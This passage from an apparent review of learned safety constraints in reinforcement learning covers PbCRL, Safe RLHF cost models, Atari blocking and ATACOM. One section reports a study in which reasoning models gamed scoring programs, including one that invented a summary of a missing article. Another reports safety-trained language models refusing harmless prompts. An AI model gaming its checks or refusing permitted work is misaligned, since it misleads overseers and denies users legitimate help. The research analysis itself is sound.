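Better training on the same labels may not solve the problem. In the earlier example, five runs have true costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, and their average is over the limit of 5. If the last run cost 6 instead of 40, the average would be 3.2 and the policy would be safe. Both cases produce the same ranking and verdicts, so the learner can tell them apart only by using other information, such as the fact that a run's cost is the sum of its steps' costs. A network that has learned that every collision costs the same will give a run with 40 collisions a high total. The experiments suggest that the standard model does not learn this well enough.

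#### The dead zone

PbCRL changes how the model treats unsafe runs. In the standard model, the probability that a run is unsafe is 1/(1 + exp(−Ĉ)). PbCRL replaces it during training with

1 / (1 + exp(δ − Ĉ)),

where δ is a positive number. An unsafe run now has to have a cost well above δ, and not just above zero, before the model becomes confident. Li and colleagues call the region between zero and δ the dead zone. For an unsafe run with a learned cost of 1, the standard model is already 73% confident. With δ = 1 it is only 50% confident, and training pushes the cost upwards almost twice as hard.

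Li and colleagues prove that, after the same number of training steps, every unsafe run has a higher learned cost with the dead zone than without it. They conclude that the learned distribution has a heavier tail. In the proof, they treat each run's cost as a separate number that depends only on that run's verdict. Under the same assumptions, the increase is less than δ, because the new loss is the old one shifted by δ. A run slightly over the limit and one ten times over it both gain less than δ, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that learned costs are proportional to how far runs exceed the limit.

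The right size of δ therefore depends on how bad the unsafe runs are. During policy training, PbCRL adjusts δ by comparing the share of runs the model predicts to be unsafe with the share the evaluator rejects. If the model predicts 20% and the evaluator rejects 30%, δ should rise. Because the labels show only whether a run is unsafe, this adjustment corrects the number of unsafe runs directly but their severity only indirectly.

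PbCRL's loss has another term, which rewards a wide spread of learned costs because an agent learns slowly from a nearly flat cost function. On the Goal task, removing this term left the final cost almost unchanged but lowered the return from 23.4 to 20.7. Making the term ten times stronger destabilized training and cut the return to 6.5.

#### Results

The table shows the average oracle cost of the trained policies over five runs, with the return in brackets. The standard preference model is a Bradley–Terry model without the dead zone.

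| Task and limit | Trained on oracle cost | PbCRL | Standard preference model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

PbCRL stayed within the limit on all three tasks, and on two of them it matched the return of the policy trained on the oracle cost. That policy slightly exceeded the limit on Goal and Push, so an excess of about one unit is weak evidence that a constraint is wrong. The standard model's excess of 7 to 11 is much too large to discount for this reason.

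On three tasks with speed limits, the differences were smaller. With a cost limit of 5, the standard model's costs were between 4.9 and 5.9, and PbCRL's were all just under 5. This roughly fits the heavy-tail explanation if speeding on one step is less likely than a collision to lead to a long series of violations.

The Button result also shows why accuracy is a poor test of a learned constraint. The standard model classified 82% of runs correctly as safe or unsafe, and PbCRL only 80%, so a designer who judged by accuracy would have chosen the model that led to a cost of 51. That model's agent stayed just within the learned limit of zero, with an average learned cost of −0.5, so the error was in the sizes of the costs the model had learned.

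RLSF made the opposite error and overestimated cost. On Button, its agent had a true cost of 4 but a learned cost of 78, so it gave up nearly all its reward and still didn't satisfy the learned constraint. RLSF did well on Goal in the original experiments, and the difference is probably mainly due to the labels. Chirra and colleagues had a label for every step in Goal, while Li and colleagues gave every method feedback on whole runs and attribute RLSF's caution to this. A long run in Button almost always contains some collision, so harmless states appear mostly in unsafe runs, like the corridor that leads to the crossing.

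Further tests suggest that the dead zone causes PbCRL's improvement. With everything else unchanged, setting δ to 0 raised the cost on Goal from 18.5 to 28.1, while setting it to 2 lowered the cost to 16.5 and slightly reduced the return. Li and colleagues also measured the distance between each learned cost distribution and the true one. On Goal, it was 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for the standard model.

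Lowering the standard model's threshold by hand also reduced its true cost, although Li and colleagues found a worse balance between cost and return. They object that a designer with only labels would not know how far to lower it. The same objection applies in part to the initial choice of δ = 1, because they supported that choice with experiments that used the oracle cost for comparison.

Labeling runs by the policy in training helped as well. In PbCRL, 18,000 of the 20,000 questions are about recorded runs and the other 2,000 are about runs by that policy. Without those 2,000, the cost was 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over the limit. This fits the theoretical concern that optimization moves a policy away from the data on which its constraint is accurate.

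### Where the labels came from

A program generated the labels from the oracle cost in all the robot and driving experiments with RLSF and PbCRL, and in the 12 main tasks of Low and colleagues. Li and colleagues describe this as standard practice, because asking people thousands of questions would be too expensive. The exception in their paper is a small language-model test, which uses human comparisons from an earlier project, Safe RLHF.

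Low and colleagues ran one small test with a person, using a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. There was no task reward, so the agent's only goal was to avoid rejection. In each of three repetitions, the person watched 100 runs and rejected those in which the runner fell within 150 steps. The person then judged ten new runs per repetition in the same way to score the policy. It stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs, compared with 15 for RLSF and 10 for a simpler method. The five-run lead over RLSF is too small to establish much, but the test shows that the algorithm can learn something from a person's verdicts.

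To imitate human error, researchers usually flip some of the program's labels at random. When Low and colleagues flipped 5% of them, the cost on one of four tasks rose from 18 to 34, over the limit of 25, while the other three stayed within it. At 20%, three of the four exceeded the limit. When Li and colleagues flipped 10% of the preferences on Goal, the distance between PbCRL's learned costs and the true ones more than doubled, from 16.8 to 36.8. The standard model's distance was still larger, at 60.1, but with 30% flipped, PbCRL was no longer closer to the true costs than the standard model.

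Randomly flipped labels are easier to handle than consistent errors, because they partly cancel out as the number of labels grows. None of these noise tests includes a person who makes the same mistake every time, such as not realizing that a robot is about to lose its balance or never thinking to object to a broken vase.

### The true constraint is also hand-written

The deeper limit of these experiments is that a designer wrote the oracle cost by hand, so it can have the same faults as any other hand-written rule. In Safety Gymnasium, a collision has a cost of 1 whether the robot brushes an obstacle or hits it at full speed. If the designer had forgotten to count vases, an agent that learned the oracle cost exactly could break them and still get a perfect score.

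The thresholds have even less to do with harm. Li and colleagues allow an average cost of 20 on Goal and 40 on Button, because Button is harder. When they lowered Button's limit to 20, the return of the policy trained on the oracle cost fell from 9.0 to 2.6 on that task. Task-specific limits are sensible for comparing algorithms, since a test that every method fails can't show which is better. But with these limits, 38 collisions count as safe on Button while 27 count as unsafe on Goal, although nothing suggests that a collision matters less on Button.

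The experiments are therefore useful for measuring estimation error. The oracle cost was needed to discover that the standard preference model was accurate about individual runs but wrong about their average. The experiments can't measure specification error, because their design assumes there is none.

In these experiments, policies trained on the oracle cost usually earn more reward than policies trained on learned constraints, but this does not show that hand-written constraints are better. The oracle cost is also the function used to score the policies. A real designer does not have that function and might write a rule that differs from the intended constraint by more than PbCRL's learned function differs from the oracle cost.

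Papadopoulos and Vouros also used the oracle cost in tuning, adjusting every method to improve its balance of reward and oracle cost. PbCRL learns from recorded runs of a PPO-Lag agent, and elsewhere in the paper PPO-Lag trains on the oracle cost. If the recorded agent did too, the data would include many runs close to the true limit, where labels are most informative. A designer who needs to learn a constraint because nobody can write it down could not tune a method or collect data this way.

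The tasks also fit poorly with the examples used to motivate learning constraints. Low and colleagues begin with a driver who may leave the lane to avoid a pothole, and Chirra and colleagues with aggressive lane changes, which are hard to define. Both then test mainly on speed limits, boundaries and collisions, which a designer can write in a line or two. Learning a constraint has the least to offer in such cases. The driving simulator that Chirra and colleagues use is closer to the motivating examples because its cost depends on speed, position and distance to other cars, but that cost is still a formula.

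Testing whether learned constraints are better than hand-written ones would require a standard independent of both. One group of designers could write a cost function from a description of the task, while another spent the same number of hours labelling runs from which a cost function would be learned. Researchers would then train a policy on each cost function with the same algorithm. Judges who had seen neither the written function nor the labels would watch both policies and record every harm they noticed, including harms that nobody had listed in advance.

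## Studies with human judgments, human driving and language models

In most of the studies below, people supply the judgments or demonstrations that a program supplied in the simulation experiments, so the data include human mistakes, habits and disagreements. A learned constraint is also harder to check, because there is often no known true constraint to compare it with.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

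In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch every frame of slowed-down Atari games as an agent learned to play them. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action, and the agent took a safe one instead and received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker learned from these decisions which actions to block, and it replaced the person for the rest of training.

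The researchers chose one catastrophe for the agent to avoid in each game: moving its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from about one per 200 frames to one per 10,000, but the rate never reached zero.

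An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker did much worse. In Road Runner, an agent can earn more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by moving on to the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The Blocker presumably failed to block this because the position looked unlike its training examples.

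The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labeled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The overseers had been two of the researchers, who knew exactly what counted as a catastrophe. Even well-informed labelers can evidently make mistakes that matter a great deal once an agent optimizes against them.

The labor is also a problem. The time a person needs is

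time per frame × frames per catastrophe × number of catastrophes needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Examples were plentiful because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After it learned not to, it tried only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments without new techniques.

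Robotics researchers have since tried to reduce this work. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most systems that learn from human interventions still need an operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and make the corrections. In the paper's own system, a second learned agent chooses when to intervene and which correction to make, but a person stays ready to take over if that agent fails.

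In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) favor blocking actions over penalizing them heavily, because an agent may accept a penalty in exchange for a larger reward later. But they note that the person doing the blocking has to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes, which is often harder than judging an outcome. For example, a person needs some medical knowledge to object to a dangerous prescription, but not to see that a patient has been poisoned.

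Saunders and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing only catastrophes that the agent could still avert at the last moment. They contrast these with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. For harder cases, Leike and colleagues suggest that other AI agents, trained on simpler tasks, could help the person judge. They leave open whether these agents' errors would accumulate.

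### Limits inferred from highway driving

Demonstrations spare people from labeling, and there are plenty of recordings of human drivers. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2023) inferred a constraint from about 100 drives filmed by drone on German highways. Like the game between a policy and a cost function, their algorithm alternates between training a policy on a known reward and adjusting the cost, but it keeps the drivers' average total cost below a fixed threshold. Because the limit applies to an average, one driver's brief lapse doesn't rule out a constraint, whereas it would in Scobee and Sastry's method.

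The algorithm inferred that a car should leave a longer gap at higher speed. The learned gap, measured between the centers of the two cars, was roughly 60 to 80 m at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 125 to 150 m near 40 m/s. At either speed, the car would take about three to four seconds to cover that distance. The gap roughly doubles when the speed doubles, as would the distance a car travels during its driver's reaction time, whereas braking distance would quadruple.

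Nobody knows the true constraint for these drivers, so the result can't be checked directly. Two other methods, trained on the same drives, inferred a gap of 160 to 180 m near 40 m/s. Gaurav and colleagues prefer their own result partly because it assigns a high cost to fewer of the situations the drivers were in. This is a sensible test of fit, but a constraint that allowed everything would pass it perfectly. Better evidence comes from four small simulated tasks with known constraints, where their method had a mean squared error of 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.31 for the other two. That supports the algorithm in general, but not the particular number of seconds. A more direct test would check whether gaps the constraint forbids lead to more crashes or emergency braking than gaps it allows.

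The designers also made several choices that the data could not correct. The simulated car's state had 14 features, but the constraint function received only the car's speed and the distance to the car in front, so it could not learn to require a longer gap when, for example, the car was steering sharply. They fixed the threshold in advance, reasoning that doubling both the cost and the threshold changes nothing, but the choice matters because their network's output cannot exceed 1. In their grid experiments, higher thresholds led the algorithm to assign high costs to more states. They acknowledge that if the drivers were not optimal for the assumed reward, the method would probably learn a constraint that made them look optimal.

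A second experiment shows how a learned constraint can encode the task itself. Gaurav and colleagues inferred a limit on sideways speed from about 1,000 recorded lane changes, all made with no other vehicles nearby. The learned limit mostly forbids moving away from the target lane. They consider this reasonable, and it matches what the drivers did. But a driver who finds another car in the target lane should move back, and this constraint would discourage that. Similarly, the reversed steps in the CERES experiment taught an agent that retreat was dangerous.

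A hand-written limit for the same kind of data looks no better. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses these highway recordings, but sets the true constraints by hand, as a speed of at most 40 m/s and a distance of at least 20 m. At 40 m/s, a car covers 20 m in half a second. Like the half-meter rule for the braking robot, this rule requires the same distance at every speed, a fault the learned constraint at least corrects.

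*DRIVE* (2025) similarly learns from human drivers. It fits a cost to each change of state so that the changes seen in human driving are as probable as possible. Common behavior therefore receives a low cost, and if most of the recorded drivers follow other vehicles too closely, the car will too.

### A learned cost for harmful text

Nobody has a formula that separates harmful text from harmless text, so the case for learning constraints is much stronger for text than for the speed limits and boundaries in most robot benchmarks. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers with a high predicted reward. A single reward has to balance helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates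 the two by learning a cost model for harm.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Annotators label each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which include hate speech, privacy violation and animal abuse.
2. The annotators compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels, so that unsafe answers should have a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.
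4. The language model trains to maximize the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below a threshold, with a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit.

The cost model combines comparisons and labels in a Bradley–Terry model by treating each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly at the limit, as PbCRL later did for robots. Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times. Before the second and third rounds, they tried to provoke harmful answers from the current model and added the prompts that worked. This applies the remedy of collecting new labels on the policy's own behavior. The remedy is relatively safe for text, because a harmful answer that only an annotator reads does little damage.

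Annotators judged 53% of the model's answers to the test prompts harmful before training and 2.45% after three rounds. The model also became more helpful. On the usual interpretation of the ratings Dai and colleagues report, people would prefer its answers to the original model's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights for the cost in place of the multiplier, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

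This is good evidence that a learned cost can reduce the harms its labels describe. But the limit applies only to the average cost, and costs here can be negative, so very safe answers can offset a harmful one. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues originally wrote the constraint for every answer, but replaced it with one on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that each answer would satisfy it.

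Many of the test prompts also target the same 14 harm categories used in training, so the evaluation could easily miss a harm that is not among them. The categories can also be too broad. One covers discussions of divisive topics or political ideologies. An annotator who applied it literally would label a fair summary of two parties' tax plans as unsafe, and the cost model would learn to penalize such summaries because of an error in the hand-written list.

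### When annotators disagree

Dai and colleagues tested about 200 candidates and selected 70 annotators who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. These annotators still agreed with each other on safety only 66.5% of the time. They agreed even less often, 61.7% of the time, when asked for a single overall preference instead of separate judgments of helpfulness and harm.

A rough calculation shows how much disagreement between annotators limits the cost model's measured accuracy. If every comparison has a right answer and each annotator independently picks it with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Their agreement rate of 66.5% then implies that p is about 79%, so a perfect cost model would match a single annotator's choice only about 79% of the time. The cost models in the three rounds matched the annotators' rankings on 74% to 76% of test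 pairs. On these assumptions, a larger network could not improve that figure much, because most of the remaining disagreement comes from errors in the labels.

Shared mistakes do more damage than independent ones, because they don't cancel out. Suppose a share q of annotators would label a certain answer unsafe. If the cost model learns from many such labels and fits them exactly, and nothing else affects the answer's cost, it settles at

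C = ln( q / (1 − q) ).

| Annotators who label the answer unsafe | Learned cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 |
| 40% | −0.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

The cost therefore reflects how many annotators object, not how serious the harm would be. If an answer recommends a fatal combination of two common medicines and only one annotator in ten knows enough to notice, its cost is −2.2, well within the safe range. A vulgar joke that nearly everybody flags has a cost of 4.6. Hiring more annotators from the same pool would not help, because the share who notice would stay the same. This is another form of Leike and colleagues' point about understanding. Labelers can flag only the consequences they foresee, and when only a few foresee a harm, the majority's labels determine the cost.

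Comparisons could correct some of this, but only if annotators rank the medical answer as worse than others, which requires the same knowledge.

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about values, such as how much political discussion a model should take part in. Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine them. In practice, the researchers who run a labeling project partly decide this. Dai and colleagues checked at least 10% of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of what they checked. They did not require complete agreement, partly because this could have added their own biases to the data.

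### Errors in cost models and needless refusals

Several successors to Safe RLHF change how the constraint works during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and aims to provide one that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs and not only the average, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

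A guarantee about the learned cost can rule out violations caused by poor training, but it can't correct the answer about medicines, because that answer satisfies the learned limit.

The cost model's training can also leave harmless answers with borderline scores. Suppose two answers are both harmless and the better one has a fixed cost of −1. The safety label pushes the other answer's cost down, but the comparison pushes it up because the model has to rank that answer as more harmful. These two pressures balance at −0.5, halfway to the limit of zero. A harmless answer that often loses such comparisons can end up close enough to zero for a small error to make it count as harmful.

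Other researchers also use these cost models as judges. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) measures the harmlessness of its own language models with the cost model from the Safe RLHF project. If the cost model and the language models it scores learned from labels with the same gap, a good score would not reveal that gap.

When safety training makes a language model overestimate harm, the model usually errs by refusing harmless requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that several prominent models of 2023 refused innocent questions because they contained words such as "kill". *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) still describes such refusals as a common result of safety training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training led two models to block more than 90% of harmful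 prompts, but they also refused over 20% of prompts that only looked harmful.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers a convincing explanation. A harmful training example usually contains harmless parts, and the model learns to associate those with refusal too. For example, a model trained to refuse a request for step-by-step instructions to pick a neighbor's lock might also refuse a question about replacing one's own lock. The harmless corridor in the RLSF example acquired a high cost in the same way.

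To reduce unnecessary refusals, the harmless examples added to training have to resemble the harmful ones. In one of the paper's experiments, training with a general collection of harmless requests raised refusals on a set of harmless test prompts from 10% to 67%. Harmless requests built from the triggers gave a much better balance between safety and usefulness. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) likewise cites evidence that models often overgeneralize from a request's words or meaning even when the request has no harmful intent.

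Kim and Kumar instead train a model to explore harmful ideas in its private reasoning before it writes a safe answer, on the theory that this helps it distinguish harmful requests from those that only look harmful. They report fewer needless refusals and better resistance to attacks on the reasoning.

Most of this evidence comes from models without a separate cost function. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, for instance, trains models directly on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The textbook also cautions against blaming the training method for the refusals of 2023, because developers choose what to train for and can now test for needless refusals. Still, the findings suggest that examples of harm teach models to avoid too much. A learned cost would probably fail in the same way if its data contained few harmless cases that look dangerous.

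### Constraints learned from text

A constraint in plain language would be easier for people to check than a network's output. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning such constraints from examples of good and bad behavior. The experiment is much simpler than the title suggests. An agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid and receives its position as a sentence, such as "You are in room (2, 1)". One room is dangerous, and a second becomes dangerous after 100 rounds of training.

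In the basic version, the learned constraint is a table of the estimated probability of danger for each room and direction, with no rule in words. The examples come from runs that either entered or avoided a dangerous room, so the right answer here was known in advance.

The study is still useful because it includes a hand-written constraint, which few experiments of this kind do. This constraint assigns a 99% probability of danger to every move into a dangerous room and 1% to every other move. The table shows the results from before the second room became dangerous, averaged over ten trials. In the second version, the agent is built on DistilBERT, a small language model.

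| Agent | Constraint | Reached the goal safely | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | learned | 21% | 0.83 |
| Basic | hand-written | 21% | 1.10 |
| Basic | none | 16% | 1.76 |
| DistilBERT | learned | 20% | 0 |
| DistilBERT | hand-written | 90% | 0.08 |
| DistilBERT | none | 30% | 1.34 |

For the basic agent, the difference between the learned and hand-written constraints is small compared with the variation between trials. The hand-written constraint was also correct, so the agent's violations of it must come from the training, which only penalized the agent for danger and did not stop it from entering a dangerous room.

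Chua and colleagues emphasize that the DistilBERT agent with the learned constraint committed no violations, but it reached the goal only 20% of the time, against 90% with the hand-written constraint. The spread of the results is what one would expect if it always succeeded in two trials and never in the other eight. An agent that stayed in the safe rooms and never reached the goal would also commit no violations, so zero violations is weak evidence that the learned constraint was better. The hand-written constraint looks clearly preferable here, although in this task the designer knew exactly where the danger was.

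### Specification gaming in reasoning models

Large language models now act as agents in tasks where someone has to specify what counts as success. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users would not want. In one, the model must answer questions stored in separate files, but one file is empty. The scoring program checks only that every question has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

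Every leading model tested exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In each pair, the later model exploited the scoring 32% to 170% more often. The average increase across the pairs was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks. Greater ability probably explains part of the increase, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. But reinforcement learning evidently did not teach these models to respect the intention behind a score.

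The study can't show whether a cost model like the one in Safe RLHF would have prevented the invented summary. Its tasks contain flawed scores rather than learned limits, and it doesn't compare a model trained with a separate cost function against the same model trained without one. An annotator who saw only the finished answer might well have labeled the summary safe, because a plausible summary of a missing article looks much like a real one.

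Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested two simple measures that require no learning. They allowed models to give up on a task they could not complete, and explicitly told models not to exploit particular features of the task. Both substantially reduced the exploits, but neither eliminated them.

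## Constraints that are partly written and partly learned

Designers often know only part of a constraint. For example, the designer of the braking robot may know that the safe distance depends on speed without knowing the braking rate. Several methods let designers write the part they know and learn the rest from data. The errors that remain depend on which parts are written and which are learned.

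### Learned numbers in a written formula

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, have the designer write the form of a rule and leave its numbers blank. The rule is a formula in signal temporal logic, the notation that Siu and colleagues' participants found so hard to check. For a robot that must stay between two boundaries, the template is

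always not (x < a or x > b),

where x is the robot's position and the algorithm has to learn a and b.

The algorithm starts with ten safe and ten unsafe runs and searches for the numbers in the formula that best separate them. It then uses a Lagrange multiplier to train a policy under the resulting formula and runs the policy 50 times. An expert labels each run as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm fits the numbers again. It stops when a chosen share of the runs is safe (90% in two tasks and 75% in the hardest). In the experiments, a script labeled the runs using the true formula, in place of the expert.

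| Task | Numbers learned | Labeled runs | Cost with no constraint | Cost with true formula | Cost with learned formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | about 470 | 390 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Goal | 16 | about 870 | 49 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Running under a speed limit | 1 | about 320 | 958 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The paper does not make clear whether the last column counts violations of the true formula or of the learned one. Either way, the method did well with one or two unknown numbers and much worse with 16.

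The learned numbers are more informative. In Circle, the true limits were −1.20 and 1.00, and the learned ones were −0.93 and 1.06, so the formula was too strict at the lower limit and slightly too loose at the upper limit. In Goal, the robot had to avoid eight circular hazards with a radius of 0.4. The algorithm placed one of them 0.6 from its true center, so the learned circle covers only about 14% of the real hazard. Yet the formula misclassified only about 5% of the labeled runs.

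The designer also fixed the number of hazards and their radius, so the algorithm could not have learned about a ninth hazard. If the expert labeled runs as unsafe because the robot broke a vase, no choice of numbers would separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones. The error rate would stay high, so the designer would at least have a sign that the template was wrong. If the expert ignored vases too, there would be no such sign. The template also affects consequence errors. The braking robot could learn the correct c of 0.25 if the template were "distance at least c times speed squared", but if it were "distance at least c", any c would be too small at high speed or needlessly large at low speed.

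*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents a method that needs no template for the unknown constraint. The designer writes down how the robot moves and any known limits, and a flexible statistical model represents the unknown constraint. The learner chooses start and goal points for which a demonstrator's best route should touch the constraint's boundary where the model is least certain. In simulations and on a real robot arm, this recovered constraints more accurately than choosing the points at random. The designer still decides which quantities the unknown constraint can depend on. If those quantities include position but not speed, the learner can't find a stopping distance.

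### Rules in ordinary language

People who can't write a constraint as a formula can usually describe it in a sentence. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) built a set of simulated tasks called Hazard World to test whether an agent can learn what such sentences refer to. They showed crowd workers rules such as "dangerous block: lava, number of times: 5" and asked them to explain each rule to a friend. They collected 984 sentences for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some limit the number of visits to a hazard, others set a minimum distance, and others apply only after a certain event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

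In the grid, a network called the constraint interpreter takes in the sentence and the agent's view of the 7 × 7 cells around it. It outputs a mask of the forbidden cells and a threshold for the number of violations allowed. The researchers supply the true masks and thresholds it learns from. A policy then learns from its own observations and the task's reward, using the interpreter's outputs in place of the true mask and threshold.

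Yang and colleagues tested the agent on sentences it had not seen, with a new reward and no cost signal. In the grid, it earned more reward and committed fewer violations than an agent that processed the sentence and the view together without a separate interpreter. It could also obey several rules at once without retraining, because the masks can be added together. The researchers acknowledge that the scores leave a lot of room for improvement.

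An error can come from the sentence or from its interpretation. One worker wrote that water hurts "if you are two steps or less" away, which forbids a distance of exactly two steps. The instructions defined a minimum distance of 1 as staying at least one step away, so a minimum distance of 2 should allow exactly two steps. If that was this worker's rule, the sentence is one step too strict. The interpreter trains on the original rules, so it could learn to correct this mistake if many workers made it. A later user who meant the same words literally would then get a looser rule than they wrote.

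The tests also leave out sentences that a student judged to be off topic or unclear about what to avoid, so the results don't show how the agent would handle a vague instruction. The grid interpreter has learned only about lava, water and grass, so it could not reliably apply a rule about vases. If it had learned about vases, someone would still have to notice the robot breaking one, but could then add a rule in a few seconds without a programmer.

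### Known limits as equations

Robot designers know some limits exactly, such as how far each joint can turn and where the edge of a table is. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, analyze ATACOM, a method that represents such limits as equations and confines the agent to actions that satisfy them.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall, and x is its distance from the wall. The limit is 0.5 − x ≤ 0. ATACOM adds a slack variable μ, which measures the room left before the limit:

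0.5 − x + μ = 0.

At 2 m from the wall, μ is 1.5. An action has to change x and μ together so that the sum stays at zero, and μ can change only at the rate

(exp(βμ) − 1) × u,

where the agent chooses u and the designer chooses β. With β = 1, the factor in front of u is about 3.5 when μ is 1.5, about 0.1 when μ is 0.1, and zero at the limit. The robot therefore slows down as it approaches and stops at the limit, whatever the agent chooses, but it can still move along the wall. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an explanation by ATACOM's developers, compares this to a point on a sphere, which stays on the surface as long as its velocity is tangent to it. Digital controllers act in small steps and drift slightly, so ATACOM includes a correction that pulls the robot back.

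This made it possible to practice on a real robot arm that plays air hockey, whereas CERES would have had to crash the arm to learn its limits. A policy that scored on 87% of its shots in simulation scored on only 12% on the real table. After 3,000 more practice shots over about 24 hours, it scored on 71%, and its violations in the evaluations stayed close to zero.

ATACOM relies on the designer for a model of the robot and for constraints that always leave at least one action that satisfies them all. In simulation, models that overestimated the arm's top speed generally led to more violations than models that underestimated it. Liu and colleagues say only careful constraint design can ensure that such an action always exists, and the half-meter rule doesn't ensure it for a robot that needs one meter to stop. Even with good constraints, the guarantee covers each step but not the long run.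 Robohub gives the example of prey that avoids each predator individually until the group has trapped it.

In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a bad written constraint. They trained a simulated three-joint air hockey arm with three versions of ATACOM. The first had a carefully written constraint that the arm could always keep satisfying, like a correct stopping-distance rule. The second had a written constraint without this property, like the half-meter rule. The third, D-ATACOM, learned its constraint. At each step it received a measure of how far the arm exceeded a limit, and learned to predict the discounted total of future excesses. It predicted a range of possible totals and restricted the average of the worst ones.

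The agent with the badly written constraint did about as well as an agent with no constraint, and violated the limits about as much. D-ATACOM had few violations, and its reward approached that of the agent with the well-written constraint, although it learned slowly and hit cautiously near the edges of the table. This is some of the most direct evidence that learning can correct a consequence error. The evidence does not extend to harm-definition errors, because the researchers supplied the limits and the measure of each violation. D-ATACOM also needs a model of the robot and has to visit unsafe states to learn about them.

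The written and learned parts can also work together. Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, gave a pendulum-balancing agent a written safety monitor that missed some unsafe states. A second network learned from the monitor to estimate which other states were unsafe and to block actions there, reducing violations by 37%. Ro and colleagues had not yet worked out how to ensure that the network covers every unsafe state, or how to correct the monitor with what the network learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), the designer writes the rule against collisions, and a learned function measures the distance to objects with complicated shapes. An error in that function would make the robot misjudge the distance even if the rule is right.

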